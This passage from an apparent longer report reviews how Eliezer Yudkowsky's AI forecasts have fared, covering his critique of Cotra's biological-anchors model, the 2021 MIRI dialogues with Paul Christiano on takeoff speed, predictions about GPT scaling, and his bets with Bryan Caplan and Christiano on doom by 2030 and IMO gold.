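In December 2025 Yudkowsky wrote that his critique stood out as "clearly correct in retrospect". Alexander, whose verdict was more mixed, didn't think anything since 2020 amounted to the paradigm change Yudkowsky had predicted. The nearest candidate was the shift around 2024 to models that use extra computation while answering, but Alexander thought this was too small to upset a forecast spanning so many orders of magnitude. AI had improved mainly because companies built huge data centres and used them more efficiently, which is roughly what Cotra had assumed.

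Alexander did give Yudkowsky credit for a more general argument, that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning paid off quickly or because researchers found something better. The first now looked more likely. Yudkowsky had allowed for it in his essay, saying that if AGI came as early as 2025, it might come by a route researchers already knew. But most of the essay was about the second.

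One of his more modest predictions did well. He said that even a fairly small change within deep learning would ruin Cotra's calculation if it reduced the computation needed by more than half every two years. With efficiency tripling every year, the computation needed halves about every eight months. He was therefore right that her allowance for better algorithms was too small, though the improvements formed a steady trend that a forecaster could have included.

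That mistake is evidence both for and against Yudkowsky's first claim, that the method is almost useless for predicting dates. In his favour, a number that Cotra had spent little time on changed the answer by a decade or two. Her model had given less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as most people now expect, so its range of dates was too narrow. On the other hand, somebody who had researched that number properly in 2020 could have used her method to predict 2030, and correcting the number shouldn't have helped if the method were as worthless as Yudkowsky said.

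The method also gave better forecasts than many people made without it. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that Cotra's 2020 report predicted $1 billion training runs in 2025. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Yudkowsky had agreed that trends in computing were the predictable part, so this doesn't refute him. But someone who relied on those superforecasters instead of the report would have been much less prepared for the 2020s.

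Forecasts have moved closer to Yudkowsky's view. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that most current estimates for AGI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that later dates came mainly from people who expected present methods to fail. Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is near the early end of that range.

AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2026, so these comparisons test an old forecast against newer ones. The corrected model's date of 2030 seems accurate partly because it matches what people now believe. If progress stalls and AGI hasn't arrived by 2045, Yudkowsky will have been right that nobody could calculate the date from how much computation a brain does, but he will have had much less reason to call 2050 too late.

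## What did the 2021 dialogues show about how Yudkowsky read AI progress?

Yudkowsky thought AI had advanced faster, and with simpler designs, than he had expected. But he didn't think anyone would reach AGI just by enlarging the language models of 2021. He defended both views in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, mainly against Christiano, Cotra and Ngo. They argued far more about how suddenly AGI would arrive than about when.

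### What the participants said about dates

The participants chatted by text on Discord, and MIRI published the transcripts. Soares moderated Yudkowsky's sessions with Ngo. On 14 September Yudkowsky posted a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", and Christiano joined him that evening. Cotra took part in the sessions that followed, often restating Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views for each other. Shulman, Shah, Karnofsky and Bensinger added comments.

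Christiano predicted in his essay that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, and neither forecast included a date.

Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this was true only if you counted backwards from superintelligence. He said that people who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected the large effects to come later, counting forwards from 2021, though neither opinion implies the other.

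Yudkowsky gave no median year, even when Cotra pressed him. On 21 September she said that he gave more than a two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, so he must disagree with expert forecasters about something before then. Bensinger later added a note to the transcript saying that the figure wasn't Yudkowsky's prediction and came from a misunderstanding.

A few remarks give weaker hints:

- Yudkowsky referred in passing to thirty years as a timeline he would "consider relatively long".
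- Christiano asked if he would be surprised to find AI "a pretty big deal" in ten years but still no AGI. He answered, "Mildly but not too surprising". The question combined two conditions, so this doesn't tell us how likely he thought AGI was by 2031.
- On 5 November he told Karnofsky that he had ended up "much too conservative about timelines" because of his arguments with Robin Hanson.

Yudkowsky was referring to his 2008 debate with the economist Hanson, who expected AI to improve gradually through many separate advances. Yudkowsky had argued that a few insights could produce a system that rapidly improved itself. The last of the three remarks is the clearest about dates, because it shows that by 2021 he expected AGI sooner than he had during that debate.

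### AlphaGo, MuZero, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said he had changed his mind because he found it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He had thought a program would need to redesign itself to get far beyond human ability, but he could now imagine people getting it there by adding computers. This evidence made him expect AGI sooner. It also made it more plausible to him that AI would spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, which would mean a slightly slower takeoff.

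DeepMind's game-playing programs were Yudkowsky's best examples. The first AlphaGo shocked him most. Each successor then did without something that people had previously had to build in. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, which was a milder shock, though he thought it showed "the end of game programming and not just the end of Go". MuZero learned Go, chess and dozens of Atari video games without being told the rules.

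Yudkowsky described AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a complicated system that combined many existing pieces. He thought only DeepMind knew how to build such a system without an earlier example to copy. He used it mainly as an example of a threshold. The first AlphaFold had much of the same technology, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

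Yudkowsky was less impressed by GPT-3. He thought it did not scale in the right way and expected AGI to look more like MuZero. In his view, GPT-3 had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns, which gave it more breadth than any person but little depth. He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations, which is nearly worthless commercially because someone still has to watch it constantly.

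Ngo asked how GPT-3 compared with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought such a person was far ahead, and could learn to write better nonsense about a narrow subject than GPT-3 if paid to practise for a year. He also said GPT-3 could one day debate an economics professor without being able to do science, if all its arguments came from things it had read. His test was whether it could produce a good argument that nobody had made before.

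Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, that enlarging such models would make them much more capable. Amodei had predicted something like this in advance, and Yudkowsky hadn't. Yudkowsky also suspected that GPT-3 had learned enough about text to produce excellent translations, if somebody could find a way to elicit them. So he thought existing models had hidden abilities, but not that these included the core of general intelligence.

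### Smooth trends or thresholds?

Christiano expected AI to improve in small steps because so many people would be working on it. In a crowded field, somebody has usually tried the easy ideas already, so a clever newcomer is less likely to leap ahead than in a field with three researchers. He thought that by the time AI could transform the world, companies would be spending trillions of dollars on it, so any system that could improve itself in a day would come years after one that needed a month.

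Yudkowsky thought important inventions often come from the edge of a big field. Plenty of people were investing in transport in 1903, but hardly any of them were building aeroplanes. Companies were spending billions on software in 2015, but AlphaGo came from a team of about fifteen people, by his estimate. The total invested in AI might therefore be a poor guide to how many people were working on the particular approach that would lead to AGI.

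Cotra described the difference between Yudkowsky and Christiano by analogy with the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Both accepted that it had flown suddenly and that aircraft then took decades to matter commercially. Yudkowsky thought AGI would be like the first flight, while Christiano thought AI's equivalent of that flight had already come in 2012, when AlexNet made neural networks popular, and that AI was now in the long period of improvement that follows.

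Yudkowsky also argued that steady changes in a design can produce sudden changes in what it does. Whether a nuclear reaction grows or dies away depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. After 10,000 generations, an average of 0.999 leaves less than a hundredth of one percent of the original neutrons, while an average of 1.001 produces about 22,000 times the original number. An AI that can improve itself might cross a similar threshold. An engineer could then truthfully say that last month's system was nearly as good, even though that system had done nothing remarkable.

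Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence has such a threshold was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans, but they haven't built even part of a space programme. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies try to make every version as useful as possible. He also guessed that the main difference between the two species was brain size. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains are three or four times heavier than ours, weren't smarter than humans. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses.

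The exchange about elephants mattered because it was indirectly about GPT-3. If evolution got from apes to people mostly by scaling up the same brain design, developers might get to AGI in a similar way, but if evolution first needed better algorithms, developers probably would too. Yudkowsky said it would be evidence for his account of human brains if GPT-style systems stopped improving until somebody changed the design.

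Shulman, who was more worried about AI than Christiano was, made the best argument against a sudden jump. He expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI did the research, which is already enough to produce an explosion. Yudkowsky's scenario also included an algorithmic leap, at about the same time, larger than any in the history of computing. Shulman thought that combination was much less likely than the acceleration alone. This is a good reason to doubt the most sudden takeoffs, but a weaker reason to doubt early AGI, which could follow from the acceleration without the leap.

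### How far ahead of schedule was AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed even about past events. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo had shown that trends break. Christiano tried to measure how far AlphaGo had departed from the trend, using "stones", the extra pieces a weaker Go player receives as a handicap.

He said that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and in 2012 the best had reached the level of a strong amateur. DeepMind estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was four or five stones stronger, and that one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. Christiano thought that version was within one or two stones of the best humans. By these estimates, programs improving at the old rate would have matched the best humans between about 2017 and 2019. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players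 in the world, in March 2016.

That looks like a lead of one to three years. But DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which was about eight stones stronger again. Christiano first judged that this put it five or six years ahead of the trend. He then redid the calculation using Elo, the rating system chess players use. The old rate of progress was around 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, he reduced the lead to between seven and nine years, though he settled on ten as his overall guess and admitted that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

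Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had looked back after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and found a measure that made the win look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before the match. But neither man had foreseen the win. Expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance, and Yudkowsky hadn't disagreed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could both reasonably cite Go as support. Go programs reached the human champion's level only slightly early, as Christiano's approach would suggest, and then went far beyond the trend, as Yudkowsky's would. Christiano explained this by saying that Go had attracted little effort until a large laboratory took it up. If he was right, the ten-year lead in Go is a poor guide to AGI, because large laboratories are already working on AGI. If AGI did arrive ten years ahead of a trend that pointed to 2050, it would come in 2040, about where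 Cotra's median moved the following year anyway.

### Two surprises that the participants checked

On 3 November Yudkowsky shared a result that, if true, he thought was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". A new program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games well from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, whereas MuZero had used 200 million. The improvement was at most 2,000-fold, since MuZero had also reached a higher standard of play.

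The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated the real improvement at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about twofold and fourfold, so another fourfold gain was not unusual. DeepMind then published similar results, which made it seem less likely that outsiders had overtaken the leading laboratory. When Karnofsky asked why the conversation had continued after Gwern's estimate, Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal. On 26 November he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that what happened was more probable on Christiano's view than on his own.

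He also admitted that he had rushed in with exciting news and hadn't been suspicious enough of this jump because his own model allowed such jumps. Expecting sudden leaps makes reports of them easier to believe, which is a weakness in someone who uses recent breakthroughs to judge how close AGI is.

Christiano said he would soon be very surprised if a single clever idea helped more than quadrupling the computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3. Christiano looked up the original paper, which reported savings in computing power of about tenfold for English-to-French translation and a hundredfold for English-to-German. He said this was more than he would have expected and counted against him, but predicted such large gains would become rarer as the field grew.

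### Jumpy progress makes dates less certain

An invented example shows how Yudkowsky's view of progress should affect a timeline. Suppose AGI is 20 units of progress away. In a steady world, researchers make one unit each year, and AGI arrives after 20 years. In a jumpy world, each year brings a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth ten units, and otherwise no progress. Average progress is still one unit a year, but reaching AGI now takes two breakthroughs.

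In the jumpy world, there is about an 8% chance that both come within five years, and about an 8% chance that AGI takes more than 40 years. The average wait is still 20 years, and the median falls only slightly, to 17. People in this world have much more reason to worry about the next five years, but they also have to take seriously the possibility that AGI is decades away.

To get a much earlier median, you also need to believe, for example, that the distance is shorter than it looks, that breakthroughs come more often, or that they add to the steady trend rather than replace it. Yudkowsky sometimes sounded as though he believed the last of these. He wanted Christiano to offer him bets on trends "breaking upward". But he also thought that existing techniques run out and researchers then have to find new ones, which can cause delays as well as leaps.

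Cotra told Yudkowsky that he was presenting his view as more uncertain than Christiano's, when it picked out a narrower range because he was "more confident in powerful AGI soon". He replied that it was Christiano who thought the world was well organised and predictable. That may be a fair criticism of Christiano, but it doesn't answer Cotra, because an unpredictable future is a reason to spread out your probability, including over the years after 2050.

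### Signs that could tell the two views apart

Christiano kept offering to bet on almost anything, while Yudkowsky said that before the final period he would mostly extrapolate the same trends as everybody else. Before they agreed on one bet, about mathematics competitions, they discussed which events would favor one man's view over the other's. Several of those events have since happened.

One was a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that this would come before AI drove world economic growth to a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end was only five years or so away, and 65% if it was further off. He didn't expect the growth to happen first in either case. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof came in November 2026, with world growth still far below 7%. If a proof by a person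 and an AI together counts, Yudkowsky's odds were better, but only by a factor of 1.2 to 2. Christiano had also said such a proof wouldn't surprise him much.

Yudkowsky thought the hypothesis might turn out to be "unfairly targetable" by methods that were still a long way from AGI. This is in tension with Soares's claim that same month that good theorem proving was very close to AGI. Yudkowsky's more cautious position has fit events better so far.

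They also discussed Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if most programmers adopted it within two. Doubling annually from $10 million in 2022 would give $80 million in 2025. By the end of 2025, a single programming tool, Cursor, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $1 billion a year. Christiano was right that programming assistants would start out poor and become steadily more useful, but he greatly underestimated how fast this would happen. Yudkowsky's range was so wide that almost any outcome, including this one, would have fit it.

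Spending on AI has fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said that investment of more than $50 billion in a single AGI project would be slight evidence for Christiano's view. By 2025 several technology companies were each spending more than that in a year, mostly on data centres. They spread the money over many models and services, so Yudkowsky's condition wasn't strictly met, but AI had become the kind of enormous industry that Christiano expected and Yudkowsky didn't.

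### Did GPT level off?

Yudkowsky's clearest technical prediction was about the size at which language models would stop getting much better. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he considered enlarging "the exact GPT architecture" to the size Cotra's method gives for a human brain and training it with "current gradient descent techniques". He mostly suspected that its performance would level off not very far beyond GPT-3. He allowed for something like a GPT-4, which didn't exist yet, but not much more.

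Yudkowsky attached similar conditions in the dialogues. He told Christiano that he was talking about scaling GPT-3 "in the most straightforward possible way". He told Ngo he wasn't convinced that a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, trained on 10^13 examples, would match a person. That network would be about 1,700 times larger than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Nobody has published the results of such an experiment. Developers found that training smaller networks on more text gave them more for their money, and they changed many other things too. The prediction, taken literally, is untested, and it may stay that way because no company has a good reason to spend a fortune on an unmodified design from 2020.

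The models that companies did build give indirect evidence. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and said it was still a transformer, trained to predict the next piece of text and then refined with human feedback, but kept its size and other details secret. GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3 at exams and programming. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, which improved again on GPT-4. But smaller models that OpenAI had trained in a new way easily beat it at hard mathematics. Simple scaling still worked, but it was no longer the most efficient way to make progress.

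The new way was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct results. OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and other companies soon followed. Much of the later progress in mathematics and programming came from this method.

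Whether this makes the prediction right depends on how large a change it was. Yudkowsky had told Christiano that he expected GPT-3's lack of understanding to disappear only after "a big architectural innovation, not Stack More Layers", and he thought AGI would take at least one more big insight and perhaps as many as four. When Christiano asked him to rate some possible changes, he was tempted to say that mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, was a small one. He thought that letting a model look up information over a text a hundred times longer would be "more of a game-changer", and that making random choices inside the network and training them by reinforcement sounded large.

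By those ratings, Yudkowsky could fairly argue that GPT-3's successors improved so much because developers added the sort of thing he said was missing. Models in 2024 could already read texts about 500 times longer than GPT-3 could, though not by the look-up method Christiano had described. Reasoning models also make random choices and learn from the results by reinforcement, although they make these choices in their written output and not inside the network.

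Christiano's forecast fits the record more closely. In the same conversation, he expected that stacking more layers would be enough, "maybe" with a change to the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. This is very nearly what developers did. They kept the transformer, made it bigger and then trained it towards correct answers as well as likely text. Alexander later judged that nothing since 2020 amounted to the paradigm change Yudkowsky predicted, which also supports this reading.

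Yudkowsky's account of what such models lacked has held up less well than his prediction about their size. He suspected that systems trained by gradient descent without much general intelligence would be worse at science than even an unintelligent person, which Ngo called a strong prediction. He thought GPT-6 or something like it might convince people in an hour's conversation that it was as smart as they were, but "more by fooling the humans". Language models have since passed the test of originality he set in his discussion with Ngo, by proving theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. He can say that they must have acquired some general intelligence along the way, but then they acquired it from a process much closer to GPT-3's than he expected, and the sudden takeoff he thought would soon follow has not happened.

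Yudkowsky hadn't changed his mind by the end of 2022, when he guessed that a larger ChatGPT wouldn't be enough for AGI. His prediction that GPT-style models would level off was a reason to expect AGI later, since researchers would have to find something new before they could go much further. If he was wrong about it, he had overestimated one of the obstacles. Someone who shared his other views in 2021 but expected GPT-style models to keep improving should have given an even earlier date than he did.

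## What did MIRI staff bet on, and how have the bets turned out?

Yudkowsky made the two best-known bets on AI by anyone at MIRI, though neither was about when AGI would arrive. In 2017 he took $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan and promised to repay double in 2030 if AI hadn't ended the world by then. A few years later he and Christiano staked their reputations, but no money, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Yudkowsky won the second bet, and the first is still open.

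### The bet on the end of the world

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, January 2017) gives the terms as Yudkowsky wrote them. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" hasn't ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030.

The remaining terms cover edge cases. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody in control of an AGI uses it to end the world on purpose, but not if somebody builds one because it seems like a great idea and turns it loose. If everyone appears to be alive and nobody definitely knows of an AGI, Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that an AI might be deceiving them.

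Yudkowsky would therefore lose even if AGI arrived in 2028, as long as it left people alive. His chance of winning can't be higher than the chance of AGI by 2030.

If Yudkowsky valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, he would break even at a 50% chance that AI ends the world before he has to repay. If *p* is that chance, his expected repayment is $200 × (1 − *p*), and at 50% this equals the $100 he received. That is the "even odds on 2030" that Scott Alexander mentioned. But most people would rather have money sooner. If Yudkowsky discounted future money at a yearly rate *r* above inflation, he would break even at *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2, which is 35% for a rate of 2%, 17% for 4%, and about zero for 5.5%.

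Caplan wrote that he was mainly betting that interest rates would stay below 5.5% after inflation, because at that rate he could double his money by 2030 by investing it elsewhere. If rates stayed lower, the bet was good for him however likely he thought doom was, since he couldn't spend an ordinary investment after the end of the world either. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. By the same reasoning, if Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at a lower rate, he should have, whatever he believed about AI.

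Yudkowsky said in a comment on the day of the announcement that the idea had started as a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president, while Caplan had won every public bet he had made. Yudkowsky wanted to exploit both streaks by having Caplan bet that the world would survive. He stressed that the bet didn't "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but also said that survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck. This suggests that he already had a gut feeling in 2017 that the 2020s were dangerous, but it doesn't imply a probability of 50%.

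Nine years later, Caplan (2026) wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn accepted it. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Because the money doubles in less than four years, he is in effect borrowing at a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. Caplan pointed out that AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, so pessimists should now think him even more likely to lose.

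Yudkowsky also has an older bet about what would happen after AGI. A reader of Caplan's blog reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance that he has to pay is 1%. The bet fits his confidence that such an AI would be fatal, but the reader mentioned no deadline, so we can't infer from it when he expected one.

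### How the IMO bet came about

The IMO is a yearly contest for high-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Winning a gold medal usually requires solving five problems, but in some years four are enough.

The bet came out of an argument over whether AI progress is smooth or jumpy. In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be at all surprised by a series of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023, followed by an AI winning IMO gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%. The Metaculus forecast for 2025 was about 8%, which Yudkowsky thought was too low. He put the probability at 16% or more.

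Christiano, who had taken part in the 2008 IMO, at first gave an AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025. After looking through ten years of past problems, he found that he had underestimated how often four solutions were enough for gold. Even imagining a very impressive theorem-proving program, he thought gold was unlikely in four of those years and difficult but possible in another four, but he could picture a machine winning it in the remaining two. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

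OpenAI announced in February 2022 that it had built a program that could solve some math olympiad problems. *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* reports that Metaculus users were then predicting that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2032. Christiano then wrote down the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the probability that an AI built before the contest could win gold, within the normal time limits, at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They borrowed the conditions from an existing proposal, the IMO Grand Challenge, but dropped its requirement that the AI be open source. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to revise his number, and after emailing him decided to treat it as exactly 16%.

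### How to score it

The scoring compares the probabilities the two men gave to the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit, because he gave that outcome 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. If no AI did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, because his 92% was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

A reader who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally beforehand should move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold medal, but only to 52% for Christiano after no gold.

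These rewards favour neither man, though they look lopsided. By his own probability, each expected to come out ahead by about a twentieth of a bit. Both should therefore have expected the bet to reveal very little about whose judgment was better, and they would have needed many more like it to find out. If Yudkowsky had made eight such bets and won only one, he would have finished roughly even.

One commenter thought that even a single bit of evidence, which would double Yudkowsky's weight, was far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely, and would have increased his weight by 5% instead. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while people really wanted to compare the two men's models of AI.

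### A near miss in 2024

In July 2024 DeepMind's programs scored 28 points, a silver medal and one point short of gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* lists problems 1, 2 and 6 as solved by AlphaProof. A separate geometry program solved problem 4. People had first translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and the programs took longer than the contest allows, so an extra point might not have settled the bet. Christiano had said in advance that he wouldn't change his views if an AI won silver, and had given a bronze or silver a probability of perhaps 20%.

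Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which is usually problem 6. He had foreseen that some kinds of problems are easier for machines than for people, so his rule was to use problem 3 instead if it was about combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was about algebra. That was the case in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 didn't count, and it didn't solve problem 3.

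### The "end of 2025" dispute

Yudkowsky had originally spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's terms required an AI built before the contest in July. If a company had built a system in October that could solve July's problems, each could have claimed to be right under his own wording.

People bet play money on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early in 2025, traders argued about whether a new model could settle the market by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano replied there that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

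Christiano posted fuller criteria before the contest. He would give no partial credit, but he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. A company could run many attempts in parallel if an automatic rule chose among them, but it couldn't enter a hundred systems and report whichever one won. Christiano said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if AIs could attempt the 2025 problems until December. He wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, but he thought it was "not crazy". With Christiano at 10%, Yudkowsky would have earned about 0.7 bits instead of one.

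### Gold in July 2025

They never had to resolve the dispute, because OpenAI announced a gold-level result on 19 July and Google DeepMind announced another two days later. Both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Each model therefore scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the Manifold market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

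The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with each other or with those of human contestants. He said a team leader could make students look much better by giving them more time, letting them work together or submitting only their best answers. He wouldn't comment on results that companies reported themselves without disclosing their methods beforehand. This is a better objection to OpenAI's result than to Google's, which the IMO's own graders had checked, and Christiano's terms required only one success.

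### What did the win show?

Yudkowsky was less wrong than Christiano, but he still gave gold only a 16% chance. Other people did better. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes an even bet made in early 2023, which implied a probability of gold above 50%. By the same scoring, a 50% forecast beats Yudkowsky's by about 1.6 bits, though ChatGPT had come out between his forecast and the bet.

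A commenter on Christiano's post guessed in 2022 that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more unusual opinion. If the guess was right, Yudkowsky's win is evidence that Christiano was too sceptical about this question, but not that Yudkowsky saw something most researchers had missed. At least one researcher was too pessimistic, though. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work on the 2025 contest, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a set of problems much easier than the contest's.

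Christiano had written in advance that if an AI won gold, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, which means he thought gold was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. By his own account, then, a win was substantial evidence for earlier AI, though to be consistent he should have lowered his 25% only to about 24% if no AI had won.

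He also said that a surprise in theorem proving would be weak evidence against his view that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields, which was the main thing he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Few people had invested in theorem proving, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. But he did think a gold would be general evidence that his forecasts were too narrow. This was closer to Yudkowsky's argument in the 2021 exchange, where Yudkowsky doubted that anyone can reliably rule out an advance more than about two years ahead.

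The winners were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, a method neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano seems to have expected. Yudkowsky thought theorem proving still needed a key trick, like the search technique that had made AlphaGo possible. Christiano mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with easy problems. He also thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, and the only problem the winning models missed was a hard one in combinatorics.

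Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the 2025 problems could hardly have shown anything new. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who put the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and a Google model had solved one rated 30 in May. An IMO usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one, and it was far beyond any existing system. Epoch AI thought the real achievement was reliability, since each model made no logical errors in five proofs with only one submission.

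The bet was about how much AI would improve after 2021, while this is a good argument only about how much it improved between May and July 2025. If AI could already solve such problems before July, Christiano had underestimated it whether or not it won a medal. The easy paper does show how much the result depended on luck. With a second hard problem, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won 0.13 bits even though AI was just as capable. Luck had worked the other way in 2024, when DeepMind's programs fell a point short of gold.

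In the discussion of the $500 bet, a commenter who appears to be Christiano said that the hardest research problems in mathematics take people 100 to 1,000 times as long as IMO problems. He said he would be surprised if taking AI from IMO gold to transformative research required more than 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation, or equally good improvements in algorithms, given a similar effort to collect suitable data. If effective compute kept growing about elevenfold a year, as it did from 2020 to 2025, that increase would take three or four years, so gold in 2025 would imply transformative research by about 2029. That is much earlier than even a 40% chance by 2040 would suggest, so he may have come to take the IMO more seriously as a milestone after 2022.

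### Why didn't they make more bets?

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a second bet in which Yudkowsky would be the one calling something very unlikely. They couldn't find any "clean disagreements" that would resolve "before the end of days", as Christiano put it.

Bets were hard to find partly because Yudkowsky rarely gave high probabilities to anything interesting. When somebody suggested betting on an event that Yudkowsky thought more likely than not, he said it would be very hard to find one that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%, because the future wasn't that easy to predict. Christiano's forecasts, meanwhile, often depended on details he would have to look up. In their conversation that November, Yudkowsky asked Christiano how surprised he would be if a single company suddenly produced really good machine translation in 2022. Christiano said he would first need to know how much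 Google spent on translation and earned from it, though he found it quite plausible that ten competent people could do much better than Google Translate.

Yudkowsky did name some events that he thought Christiano's view made more likely than his own:

- Ordinary good programmers earn $10 million a year.
- Somebody spends $10 trillion on training a single AI model.
- The world economy doubles within four years before the world ends.

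Christiano didn't expect to see many such programmers. He also thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. That left economic growth as the thing to bet on. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano offered to bet on a lower threshold, around 10% a year for four years, with a deadline of 2045.

He would win the bet if that growth happened. But Yudkowsky expected little change in growth until AI killed everyone, so he could win before 2045 only if the world was about to end. Christiano suggested paying him once the world seemed to have less than four years of growth left, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying. Yudkowsky would have almost no time left to spend the money, and they might disagree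 about whether it was time to pay.

Other people have since bet on growth. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if world output rises or falls drastically enough by the end of 2044.

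Such bets are practical when both sides expect to be alive to collect. They wouldn't have done much to test Yudkowsky's view, because someone who expects normal growth until AI suddenly kills everyone has to bet against explosive growth, as does someone who thinks AI will never have much effect. If 2033 came without explosive growth, Moll would have won, but nobody would have learned whether Yudkowsky's view was more accurate than the sceptics'.

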